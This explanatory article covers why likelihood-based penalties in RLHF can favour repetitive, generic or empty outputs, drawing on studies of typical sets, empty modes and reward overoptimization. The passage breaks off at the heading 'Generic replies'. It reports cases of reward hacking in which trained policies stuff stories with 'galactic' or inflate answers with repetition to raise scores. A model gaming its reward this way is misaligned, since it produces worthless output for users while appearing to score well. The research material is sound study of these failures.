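# Why penalties based on language-model likelihood can reward repetitive, generic or empty text

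## Why a reward model is paired with a likelihood penalty

A likelihood penalty reduces the reward a language model receives during training. The penalty grows as the model's output becomes less probable under a reference model, typically an earlier one that has only learned to predict text. Designers add such penalties because the reward usually comes from a learned scoring model, whose scores are reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and an improbable output may not resemble that data. But the most probable text is often poor, with loops, stock phrases, copied prompts or boilerplate, and sometimes it is an empty answer. The penalty can therefore favor degenerate text, which is text that is probable under the model but of little use.

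### Language models and surprisal

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. By the chain rule, the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

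Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

Researchers work with logarithms because products of many small numbers are awkward. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Surprisal is the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and predictable text has low surprisal. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The sequence has probability 0.04 and surprisal 3.2 nats, or about 1.07 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2.9, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal of text sampled from the model, and it measures how varied the samples are.

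A base model continues text, which is a different task from answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows what a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced when asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Each step could follow the last on some web page, but the output is nearly useless as an answer.

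### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways to turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, usually by fine-tuning a base model on example answers. They then ask annotators to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use these preferences to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the instruction-following model so that its answers score higher. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy and is treated as a distribution over outputs.

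Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 points higher, for example, it has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training fits the scores to the comparisons annotators made, so the score of any other answer is an extrapolation.

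### Reward overoptimization

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Early in training, the score and the real quality of the answers tend to rise together, but later the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is reward overoptimization, a form of reward hacking.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. They rewarded it using a model fitted to human preferences between stories, and checked quality on a separate creative-writing benchmark. Over 200 training steps, the reward-model score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. In a parallel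 run on counseling replies, the share that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

How far a policy can safely be trained against a reward model depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Training distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model, which is roughly how much more probable the policy's own outputs have become, on a logarithmic scale. Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises with the square root of this divergence and then declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend this rule to include the amount of data. In their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the designer allows. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further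 gain and risks overoptimization.

To test the rule's prediction about data, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. But logarithms grow slowly, so the rule, taken at face value, implies that 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Collecting more annotations is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimize against, which is a good reason to want another restraint on the policy.

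### The argument for a penalty

The case for using likelihood as that restraint has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The reward model is reliable on familiar text, meaning text similar to the preference data.
2. The base model gives familiar text high likelihood.
3. So a penalty on low likelihood keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable.

There is decent evidence that reward models are worse on unfamiliar text. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means a harder search for high scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512. On a harder and less familiar set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the drops to the atypical answers that a harder search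 finds, which lie outside the reward model's training distribution and score well through spurious correlations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, makes the same point more generally. It says that optimization moves the policy toward outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that accuracy on the original data does not guarantee accuracy on those outputs.

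Whether overrated answers look unfamiliar depends on how familiarity is measured, though. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that reward-hacked answers were extreme outliers from the starting model's answers across four language models and fifteen datasets. They measured distance inside a compressed representation trained to keep only what matters for preference, and they did not see the pattern in a standard reward model. The stories and counseling replies of Baldo and colleagues raise a related difficulty. A reply that begins with "Okay" is ordinary, but too many replies begin that way, and a penalty that scores one output at a time will barely reflect this.

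Still, the penalty works as intended in the simplest setting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, and the rare output has so much of the spurious feature that it gets the highest reward. Checking the reward on ordinary samples would not reveal this error, because the reward ranks the two common outputs correctly.

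Suppose we now subtract a penalty proportional to surprisal from the reward. The common outputs have a surprisal of 0.71 nats and the rare one 3.91. If the spurious feature ranges from 0 to 1, the rare output's lead in reward is at most 0.10, so a penalty of 0.04 per nat is enough to make the best output score highest again.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies similar reasoning in a training method that lowers the estimated value of actions not supported by the behavior policy, the source of the existing data. This removes the need for the reward model to score out-of-distribution responses, which come from a different source than its training data.

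### The missing converse

The three-output example works because the one overrated output is also the rare one, which the two premises don't guarantee. The second premise says only that if text is familiar, the base model assigns it high probability. Improbable text is therefore unfamiliar, so a rule that merely vetoed very improbable outputs would be justified. But a likelihood penalty is graded, so it rewards the policy for every nat of surprisal removed, including the nats that separate an ordinary answer from an unusually predictable one. Justifying that reward requires the converse of the second premise, that probable text is familiar, and also requires that probable text be good.

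Training a base model lowers the surprisal of the text in its corpus, but does not ensure that other strings with low surprisal resemble that text. Since probabilities sum to one, there cannot be many highly probable strings of a given length, but a policy under optimization needs to find only a few.

The word "familiar" also means something different for each model. The base model was trained on a vast corpus of general text, and the reward model on a much smaller set of answers to prompts. The ramble about 2006 is typical of a base model's output, but it looks nothing like the answers an annotator for a chat assistant would normally compare.

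Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and the policy replies "Make sure the plant gets enough light" and then repeats the sentence 24 times. Say the sentence is eight tokens long and averages 2 nats of surprisal per token the first time. Once the pattern is established, each token might add only 0.1 nats, so the 200-token reply has a total surprisal of about 35 nats. A useful answer of the same length, at a more normal 1.5 nats per token, totals 300. The penalty therefore favors the repetitive reply by about 265 nats. Only the reward model can now reject it, and the reward model's training data probably contains few replies that repeat a sentence this many times.

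The numbers in that example are invented, but a real training run showed the same behavior. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to obey formatting constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. In one run they added a bonus for likelihood, scored by a frozen copy of the starting model. Average surprisal fell from 1.50 to 0.68 nats per token. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive. Their quality, rated from 1 to 10 by another language model, dropped from 3.98 to 1.91.

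The run without the bonus failed in the opposite direction, with surprisal rising to 5.91 nats per token, answers shrinking to 152 tokens and quality falling to 2.16. Very improbable answers were therefore bad, which fits the argument for a penalty, but very probable answers were bad too. Unlike in the standard argument, a program supplied the main reward and the frozen model had already been through instruction training. Neither difference is an obvious reason to think that probable answers are good.

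### Probable, typical, familiar and good

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running four properties together. Each can occur without the others that a designer hopes will accompany it.

| Property | What it depends on | A text that has it and is still a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | High probability under the base model | One sentence repeated for a page |
| Typical | Surprisal close to that of the base model's ordinary samples | The ramble about 2006 |
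| Similar to the preference data | Resemblance to answers that annotators compared | An answer that annotators rejected |
| Good | Usefulness to the person who asked | A correct answer in a form the reward model has never scored |

"Probable" and "typical" are easy to confuse. For long texts, nearly all of a model's probability lies in its typical set, the outputs whose surprisal is close to the entropy. Each of these outputs is far less probable than the mode, the single most probable output, but there are a vast number of them.

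Similarity to the preference data makes an answer's score trustworthy, but that score can still be low, because one answer in every comparison was rejected. An answer unlike the data can also be good. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrained a reward model to give lower scores to answers it was likely to overrate, then optimized a summarization policy against it with no penalty for drift. The policy performed about as well as, or better than, the leading methods they compared, even though it ended up far from the data distribution by KL divergence, which a distance penalty would have penalized.

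Similarity can also be measured without likelihood. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and treated its errors on a new answer as a sign of unfamiliarity. When they subtracted those errors from the reward, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the reward model alone.

### Raw likelihood and KL penalties

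The argument above concerns raw likelihood penalties, which lower an output's score for being improbable under the base model, but most RLHF doesn't use them. Lambert reports that the most popular restraint as of 2026 is a KL penalty, a deduction proportional to the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, which is most often the instruction-tuned model. A policy identical to its reference receives no KL penalty, however surprising its individual outputs are, whereas under a raw likelihood penalty it could still reduce its penalty by becoming more predictable.

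The likelihood bonus and the KL penalty therefore fail in different ways, and results for one may not apply to the other. Yoon and colleagues tried both on the same small model. The likelihood bonus produced the long, repetitive answers. A stronger KL penalty, with no likelihood bonus, returned answer quality to its starting level of 3.98, but the model then satisfied only 23.0% of the constraint tests, compared with 22.2% before training.

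## The most likely text and typical text

A strong enough likelihood penalty favors the base model's mode, which is its single most likely output. The mode can be typical when outputs are very short, but it almost never is when they are long, as the example of a weighted coin shows.

### Mode and typical set

As a formula, the mode of a distribution P is

mode = argmaxₓ P(x)

The textbook definition of the typical set assumes a simple source, one that emits symbols independently and always with the same probabilities. Let H be the entropy of one symbol, in nats. For a chosen tolerance ε, a sequence of n symbols is typical if its average surprisal per symbol is within ε of H:

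| −(1/n) log P(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

This is the same as requiring its probability to lie between e^(−n(H+ε)) and e^(−n(H−ε)).

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that makes this set useful. For any ε above zero, however small,

Pr( | −(1/n) log P(X₁, …, Xₙ) − H | ≤ ε ) → 1 as n → ∞

Nearly every long sequence the source produces has a surprisal per symbol close to the entropy, H. The theorem is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. A sequence's total surprisal is a sum of n independent terms that each average H, so the mean settles near H. Each typical sequence has a probability of roughly e^(−nH), and together they hold nearly all the probability, so there must be roughly e^(nH) of them.

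The definition sets both a minimum and a maximum for surprisal, so a sequence can be too probable to be typical, as the most likely sequence often is.

### A hundred tosses of a weighted coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly ten tails is about 13%.

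| Tails | Probability of each sequence | Number of sequences | Total probability | Surprisal of each (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.03% | 12.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% | 21.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% | 32.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 54.5 |

Each extra tail divides a sequence's probability by nine. The number of possible sequences grows 100-fold from zero tails to one, 9.1-fold from nine to ten, and 8.2-fold from ten to eleven. The total probability of all sequences with a given number of tails therefore peaks at ten. The entropy of one toss is 0.325 nats, or 32.5 nats for 100 tosses, which is exactly the surprisal of a sequence with ten tails.

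All heads is therefore the best bet on one exact sequence, and it wins about once in 38,000 tries. A typical run of tosses, however, has about ten tails. In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random sequences from the same distribution. The rarer symbol appears between 7 and 16 times in each, and all fifteen are far less probable than the sequence containing only the common symbol.

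MacKay also warns against reading "equipartition" too literally, because typical sequences are not equally probable. With this coin, a sequence with seven tails is more than 500,000 times as likely as one with thirteen, though both counts are within about one standard deviation of the average. The two probabilities are close only when compared as log probability per symbol.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence is all heads, which has 0.105 nats of surprisal per toss at any length. As the number of tosses grows, the surprisal of random sequences clusters more tightly around 0.325 nats per toss, so the gap between them and the all-heads sequence does not close. If a policy could choose the tosses and its reward rose with likelihood, it would replace every tail with a head, because each replacement adds 2.2 nats of log-likelihood.

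### From coins to text

Neither assumption behind the coin example holds for text. Tokens are not independent, since each one depends on those before it. Text is also not stationary, because its statistics change from one position to the next. For example, a greeting, a list and a sign-off all follow different patterns. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that a language model may therefore have no fixed long-run entropy per token, which the textbook definition of the typical set requires.

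The most probable output can still differ from typical samples when tokens are not independent. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) gives the example of a two-token model that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9. Its most probable output repeats one token throughout and has a negative log-likelihood of 0.105 nats per token, the same as the all-heads sequence. Its typical outputs switch tokens about one time in ten.

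They also prove a version of the equipartition property that requires neither independence nor stationarity. At each position t, the model has a distribution pₜ over the next token given everything so far, and this distribution has its own entropy H(pₜ). For a long text sampled from the model,

−(1/n) Σ log pₜ(xₜ) ≈ (1/n) Σ H(pₜ)

and the probability of any fixed gap between the two sides goes to zero as the text gets longer. The proof works with the difference between each token's surprisal and the entropy at its position. Given the preceding text, this difference averages zero. The differences at separate positions are also uncorrelated, so the variance of their mean shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, as long as no token the model can emit has a probability below some fixed floor. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the models' own samples stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted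 value.

The theorem is more general than the coin version, but its notion of "typical" is weaker because the right-hand side depends on the text itself. Suppose a model is stuck in a loop and gives the next repeated token a 99% probability. The token's surprisal is then about 0.01 nats, and the entropy at that position is also close to zero, so the loop can count as typical. Mudireddy and colleagues found that very long Llama samples could be repetitive, ungrammatical and generally poor while still satisfying the rule. A remedy that tests only whether an output is typical can therefore accept bad text.

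Good text can also be atypical. Llama had evidently memorized an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, whose surprisal was several standard deviations below the entropy. Even so, the model would be unlikely to reproduce the excerpt by sampling. With a 99% chance of matching each token, a sample would be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had surprisal several standard deviations above the entropy. Part of this gap may exist because the entropy was computed from only the 100 most likely next tokens.

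### The likelihood-trap experiment

The most likely text is unusual, but that alone does not make it bad. Translation researchers already knew that searching harder for the most probable output eventually lowered quality scores. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the relationship between likelihood and quality across the whole range of likelihoods, and they say they were the first to do so.

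They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, a model publicly released in 2019. They gave it the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. Fixing the length matters because a shorter text's probability is the product of fewer factors, so it would tend to be higher. They then chose 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities and asked 146 crowdworkers (136 according to the appendix) to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

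Average ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, or about 1.9 nats of surprisal per token, and fell at higher values. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap and illustrated it with continuations of two prompts, about the Atlanta Falcons and a company's phone menu.

| Prompt | Continuation | Their label | Log-probability | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | Garbled names and fragments of email addresses | Nonsense | −229 | 7.6 |
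| Phone menu | A complaint that callers still have to change their number | Reasonable | −86 | 2.9 |
| Phone menu | A few words to finish the sentence, then the prompt again | Repetition | −23 | 0.8 |
| Falcons | A sports-page remark about the team and one of its cornerbacks | Reasonable | −74 | 2.5 |
| Falcons | A few words to finish the sentence, then the prompt again | Repetition | −14 | 0.5 |

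The labels are only illustrative, because the crowdworkers rated overall quality and did not sort continuations into kinds. Still, the examples show what kind of text lies beyond the turning point. Both repetitive continuations complete the sentence sensibly and then copy the prompt, which adds very little surprisal.

Such continuations were rare. Under 0.5% of samples had a log-probability above the cutoff, so ordinary sampling will seldom produce one. Training a policy to raise likelihood, however, pushes it toward them. The 0.68 nats per token that Yoon and colleagues measured after rewarding likelihood lies between the values for the two repetitive continuations in the table. The models and tokenizers differ, so the match is suggestive at best.

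The exact turning point deserves little weight because the curve rests on 100 sentences and raters often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on which of two continuations was better and got a kappa of about 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For some prompts the cutoff excluded almost nothing, but for others it could exclude nearly half of all samples and leave only the worse ones. The 0.5% figure therefore cannot hold for every prompt, and some contexts are so predictable that a good continuation lies above the cutoff.

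Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the curve. Their method, selective sampling, favored probable continuations but discarded any above the cutoff. It did consistently worse than the standard sampling methods, probably in part because the effect of the cutoff varied. A second test suggested another reason. Raters compared pairs of continuations with the same log-probability, one from plain sampling and the other from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favors the likelier tokens at each step. They clearly preferred the second kind. Continuations with equal likelihood can therefore differ systematically in quality, and a score based on total likelihood alone misses this difference wherever its cutoff is set.

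### The expected information hypothesis

If a fixed cutoff fails because some prompts are more predictable than others, an obvious repair is to compare each text with the entropy for its own prompt. Meister and colleagues proposed an explanation of the likelihood trap along these lines, which they call the expected information hypothesis. It holds that text people perceive as human-like usually has a surprisal in the interval

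[H(p) − ε, H(p) + ε]

where p is the distribution of natural language strings and H(p) is the entropy of a whole string. Their reasoning starts from communication. A message with too much information is hard to process, and one with too little is dull, so speakers settle on an intermediate amount and listeners come to expect it. This is a claim about people, and it does not follow from the equipartition property. The property describes which texts a model will produce, whatever anyone thinks of them.

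Nobody can compute H(p) directly, so Meister and colleagues used the entropy of a trained model instead. They tested a medium-sized GPT-2 fine-tuned to write stories and BART, an older text-to-text model, fine-tuned to summarize news. For each prompt or article, they estimated the entropy from 100 random samples from the model. They then generated texts with several methods, some that search for probable outputs and some that sample. Five annotators rated 200 examples per method and task from 0 to 7, judging the stories on fluency and naturalness and the summaries on quality and accuracy.

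For stories, the surprisal of both the human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts had much lower surprisal. The pattern remained after dividing surprisal by length. A formal test checked which texts had surprisal within ε of the entropy, with ε set to one standard deviation of the model's surprisal. The human text and the three best-rated texts for each input fell inside this interval more often than random samples did (significant at the 1% level). Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than those outside it (p < 0.001).

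The experiment gives good evidence that overly probable text gets poor ratings, but little evidence about overly improbable text. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprisal above the interval, because nearly all the generation methods favor probable text. Even the result for probable text partly reflects the choice of methods, since texts with very low surprisal came largely from methods that search for them, and those methods may have other faults. The hypothesis also does not fix ε in advance. Meister and colleagues chose one standard deviation after looking at the distributions, and they describe their evidence, which is all in English, as preliminary.

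They treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for quality, and the ramble about 2006 illustrates why. So even if the hypothesis is right, it gives a reason to distrust very probable text but no reason to trust the rest.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-2 and BART are old by the standards of 2026, but *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides a partial check on a newer base model. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B continue Wikipedia articles, sorted the results by entropy per token, and printed three random excerpts from each of the low, middle and high groups. Low-entropy text was repetitive or copied word for word from the training data, middle-entropy text was good, and high-entropy text was incoherent. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but the evidence here is only nine excerpts and Cao and colleagues' own judgment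 of them. Nobody rated the texts, so the check does not locate a turning point.

The low-entropy excerpts also show that "too probable" can describe different problems. One excerpt is a numbered list of tropical storms that continues from 3.15 to 3.25. Another, with an entropy of 0.068 per token, is a fluent encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. A reader shown only that entry might well rate it highly, but it is a poor result if the task was to write something new. If the task was to recall the article, it is perhaps a fine one.

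The main experiment by Cao and colleagues poses a problem for using a model's entropy as the standard for human-like text. They compared the surprisal of human-written text with the entropy of the model's own samples at each position. Surprisal per token stayed flat or fell slightly in human text over up to 1,024 tokens, while entropy kept rising in the models' samples because each odd token became part of the context for the next and errors accumulated. A long typical sample from a base model is therefore both worse and less predictable than human writing on the same subject.

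Making models larger does little to fix this for ordinary prose. Across four model families with up to 72 billion parameters, the error shrank very slowly with size. The fitted exponents for prose averaged around −0.05, and even an exponent of −0.10 means that cutting the error by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as much data. For code, the exponent was around −0.3, a more useful rate of improvement.

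Lowering the sampling temperature and instruction tuning, two standard remedies, both reduced entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was then too low. Meister and colleagues expect good text to cluster around a particular entropy, but these results show that it depends on the length of the text and the model's training, so a value measured on a base model may be wrong for the assistant built from it.

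### Where likelihood is a good guide

Likelihood still has some use as a measure of quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose with likelihood over most of the range, and the least likely text was nonsense, which supports rejecting very improbable text.

A similar relationship appears in a model trained with RLHF. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, sampled answers from a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful. They found a rank correlation of +0.38 between the answers' rewards and their log-probabilities under the model before RLHF. They measured quality by the score from the reward model used in training, which is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

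The same data contain a warning for anyone who would turn that correlation into a training objective. When Tan and colleagues compared large collections of answers instead of single ones, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. The reversal follows from typicality. In theory, RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β leads to a policy π that satisfies

log π(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

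where p is the original model, r is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Over a large sample from the policy, the average of log π(y) must be close to minus the policy's entropy, which is fixed. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β therefore add up to roughly a constant, and one can rise only if the other falls.

Tan and colleagues moved collections of answers along this line by changing the temperature and other sampling settings. Higher temperatures gave lower likelihood and higher reward. In this policy, pushing all the answers toward higher likelihood lowered the average reward, the opposite of what a designer who saw only the +0.38 might expect.

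Likelihood should be more useful where few answers are correct. If a model is asked for the capital of France and assigns "Paris" a 95% probability, that answer is the mode and also what the model nearly always outputs. The mode differs from typical output when probability is spread over a vast number of acceptable texts, as it is for stories and conversation. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish open-ended tasks, where variety is valuable in itself, from tasks such as translation, where accuracy matters most.

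*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) uses mathematics and common-sense questions to test a rule that accepts an answer as correct if its log-probability is above a threshold. The rule's accuracy improved quickly as the threshold rose to −2.5, leveled off, and dropped once the threshold passed −1.0. At its best, the rule was about as accurate as a 3- or 7-billion-parameter language model used as a judge (74% and 77%), but less accurate than a 70-billion-parameter judge (82%).

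The drop above −1.0 could occur without another likelihood trap, though it looks like one. A very strict threshold rejects many correct answers, which lowers the rule's accuracy even if the answers it still accepts are the best ones. Finding a trap here would require measuring how often the most probable answers are wrong.

Even in mathematics, the advantage of having one correct answer is clearest when the answer is short. A worked solution of several hundred tokens may end in a single correct number, but the steps can be written in many ways, so its total log-probability reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the number is to be right.

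## Why empty, generic and template answers are highly probable

A good answer can usually be worded in many ways, and the probability of answering well is split among them. A stock answer has few wordings, so each one can be more probable than any single good reply. Suppose a model answers a request helpfully 99.9% of the time, spread evenly over a million different replies, and refuses the other 0.1% of the time, always in the same words. Each helpful reply then has a probability of about one in a million, while the refusal has a probability of one in a thousand. The refusal is the mode, the single most probable reply, even though users would rarely see it.

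Long answers are at a greater disadvantage because each extra word is another place where wordings can differ. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), illustrates this with strings of the letters a and b, where all strings of the same length are equally likely. Suppose the model is a thousand times as likely to write 20 letters as to write nothing. That probability is split among about a million strings, so the empty string is still about a thousand times as probable as any one of them.

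### The low-entropy noise argument

Many researchers took bad modes as a sign of badly trained models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfectly trained model can have them too. ("MAP" refers to choosing the mode as the output.) Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally likely. In a fraction ε of the training examples, an error replaces the good answer with one of 10 bad ones, chosen at random. Then

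P(each good text) = (1 − ε)/N

P(each bad text) = ε/10

The bad texts are more probable than any good one when

ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N, or equivalently ε > 10/(N + 10)

| Good answers (N) | Error rate above which a bad text is the mode |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | About 1% |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Yoshida and colleagues use N = 20 for the number of translations of a very simple sentence, and N = 2¹⁰⁰ for the number of abstracts someone could write for a scientific paper. For the abstracts, suppose that one training example in a trillion is bad. Each bad text then has a surprisal of 30 nats, and each good one has 69 nats. Sampling would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion tries, but a likelihood penalty would favor it over a good one by 39 nats.

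A model that matched its data exactly would still give the bad text the highest probability, because that text is the mode of the data. A larger model or longer training would only bring the model closer to that match. Cleaner data would help, but for open-ended tasks it would have to be almost perfectly clean.

The exact thresholds are unrealistic because real answers are not equally likely. The most probable good answer can have much less surprisal than a typical one, as the all-heads sequence did in the coin example. But its surprisal still tends to grow with length, so a stock answer with a fixed probability should be more probable than any good answer once good answers are long enough.

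Favoring likely text can also remove scattered errors. Suppose a typist misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 1/10. As with the weighted coin, a typical copy has about ten errors, but the most probable copy has none. The same preference for likely text that removes these typos can also favor stock answers.

Mistakes by human raters could cause the same problem in RLHF. In a thesis, Yoshida considers a request for a sonnet, which has about 100 words. Even with only two options for each word, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable sonnets. Suppose training produced a policy that gave each of them the same probability. For the reply "I can't" to be less probable than any one sonnet, the chance that the original model writes that reply, multiplied by the chance that a rater wrongly gives it top marks, would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At least one of those chances would have to be under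 about one in a quadrillion.

Real assistants are much less varied than this. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the answers began with "Upon". Less variety gives each good answer more probability and reduces the advantage of a refusal. This helps less when the base model scores the penalty, because base models tend to be more varied.

### Exact searches for the mode

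No computer can check every possible output, but a search can still find the most probable one, the mode, because adding a token never raises a text's probability. Once the search has found a complete output with a probability of, say, one in 5,000, it can discard every unfinished output whose probability is already lower. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this method on a model that translated English news into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences, and almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 tokens.

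The standard method, beam search, extends only a few of the most probable partial translations at a time. When it kept ten, it never returned an empty translation, and it scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1, so the system worked well only because beam search usually missed that translation.

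Yoshida and colleagues later ran exact searches on a wider range of models, including the 2023 base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Adding the last sentence of a short story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
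| Alpaca-7B | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco-7B | Following instructions | 7.7% |

These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But they do show that an empty answer can be the mode even when its probability is very low. The average probability of an empty answer (a geometric mean) was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. A probability of 1 in 9,000 is about 9 nats of surprisal, and a written answer at 1.5 nats per token exceeds that after six or seven tokens.

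Some modes were bad even though they weren't empty. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was `<nooutput>`, apparently a placeholder from its training data. Guanaco's mode was often a fragment of the prompt. For example, its most probable answer to "How should I learn guitar?" was the single word "guitar". LLaMA's mode often repeated the whole prompt. Alpaca's mode for a request for popular alternative bands of the 1980s and 1990s was a numbered list that stopped after Nirvana.

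Open-ended prompts were more likely to have an empty mode, meaning that the most probable response was empty. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one correct answer, such as what Google's email service is called. Among the fine-tuned models, prompts with empty modes tended to ask for advice, plans or explanations. In translation, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of each good translation.

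*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) also provides direct evidence that good outputs divide their probability among many wordings. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each input from several translation models. For news text translated between English and German, the samples covered only 7–9% of the probability on average, and for more than 40% of sentences all 1,000 were different. Across their news and low-resource test sets, an empty translation appeared for 3% to 33% of inputs, depending on the language pair, and usually only once in the 1,000 samples.

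*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) used the same model architecture to compare translation with grammar correction, where a sentence usually has only a few acceptable corrections. As beam search became more thorough, translation scores rose and then dropped sharply, while correction scores leveled off. The most probable correction had 40% of the probability on average, so a rare generic output could hardly outrank it.

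The two tasks also had different training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of acceptable outputs. But differences among sentences within the translation task support the same conclusion. The more human translations of a sentence differed from one another, the less total probability the model's 100 best translations had (rank correlation −0.53).

### Generic replies

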